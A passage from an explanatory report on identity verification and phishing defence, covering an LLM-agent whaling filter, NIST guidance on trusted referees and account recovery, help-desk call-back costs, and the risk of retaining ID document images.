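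*An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) proposes tailoring the email filter to the person it protects. LLM agents study a professor's public information and duties, work out which false stories would seem plausible, and use the resulting profile to judge incoming email. The paper reports only a preliminary experiment. Because the profile describes the professor's weaknesses, a university would have to protect it from theft.

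### Who gets locked out

Stronger identity checks can exclude legitimate users. In 2019 the agency that runs Medicare told GAO that the alternatives to knowledge-based questions were not feasible for the people it served. GAO disagreed, but people without a phone can't receive a text message, and people who have lost their only identity document can't show it to a camera.

NIST recommends offering trusted referees, staff trained to assess people the normal process can't handle. It lists older people, people with disabilities, homeless people and victims of identity theft among those who may need one. An applicant may also bring someone to vouch for them, but that person must pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's. These exceptions cost more than asking three questions by phone. They will also attract impostors, so NIST requires the different routes to give comparable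 assurance overall.

Lost keys are a more common problem. NIST advises organisations to encourage users to keep at least two separate ways to sign in, such as a spare security key. An employer can provide a spare cheaply, but it is harder to expect a second sign-in method of someone who shares one phone with their family. Without a backup, recovery can be slow. NIST allows recovery codes posted within the contiguous United States to stay valid for up to 21 days to allow for delivery, and someone who needs a benefit payment may not be able to wait for a letter.

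Call-backs also take staff time. If a help desk handles 10,000 resets a year and each call-back adds six minutes, the extra work takes 1,000 hours, or $40,000 a year at $40 an hour. Call-backs would break even if they prevented one loss of that size each year. A company could reduce the cost by letting staff with a working security key reset their own passwords, and keeping call-backs for staff who have lost all their credentials.

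Replacing questions with document checks also creates new data to steal, such as the identity document images in Coinbase's records. An organisation that checks a passport should therefore record the result and delete the image as soon as the law allows. Otherwise, criminals could use images stolen in the next breach to impersonate the same people elsewhere.
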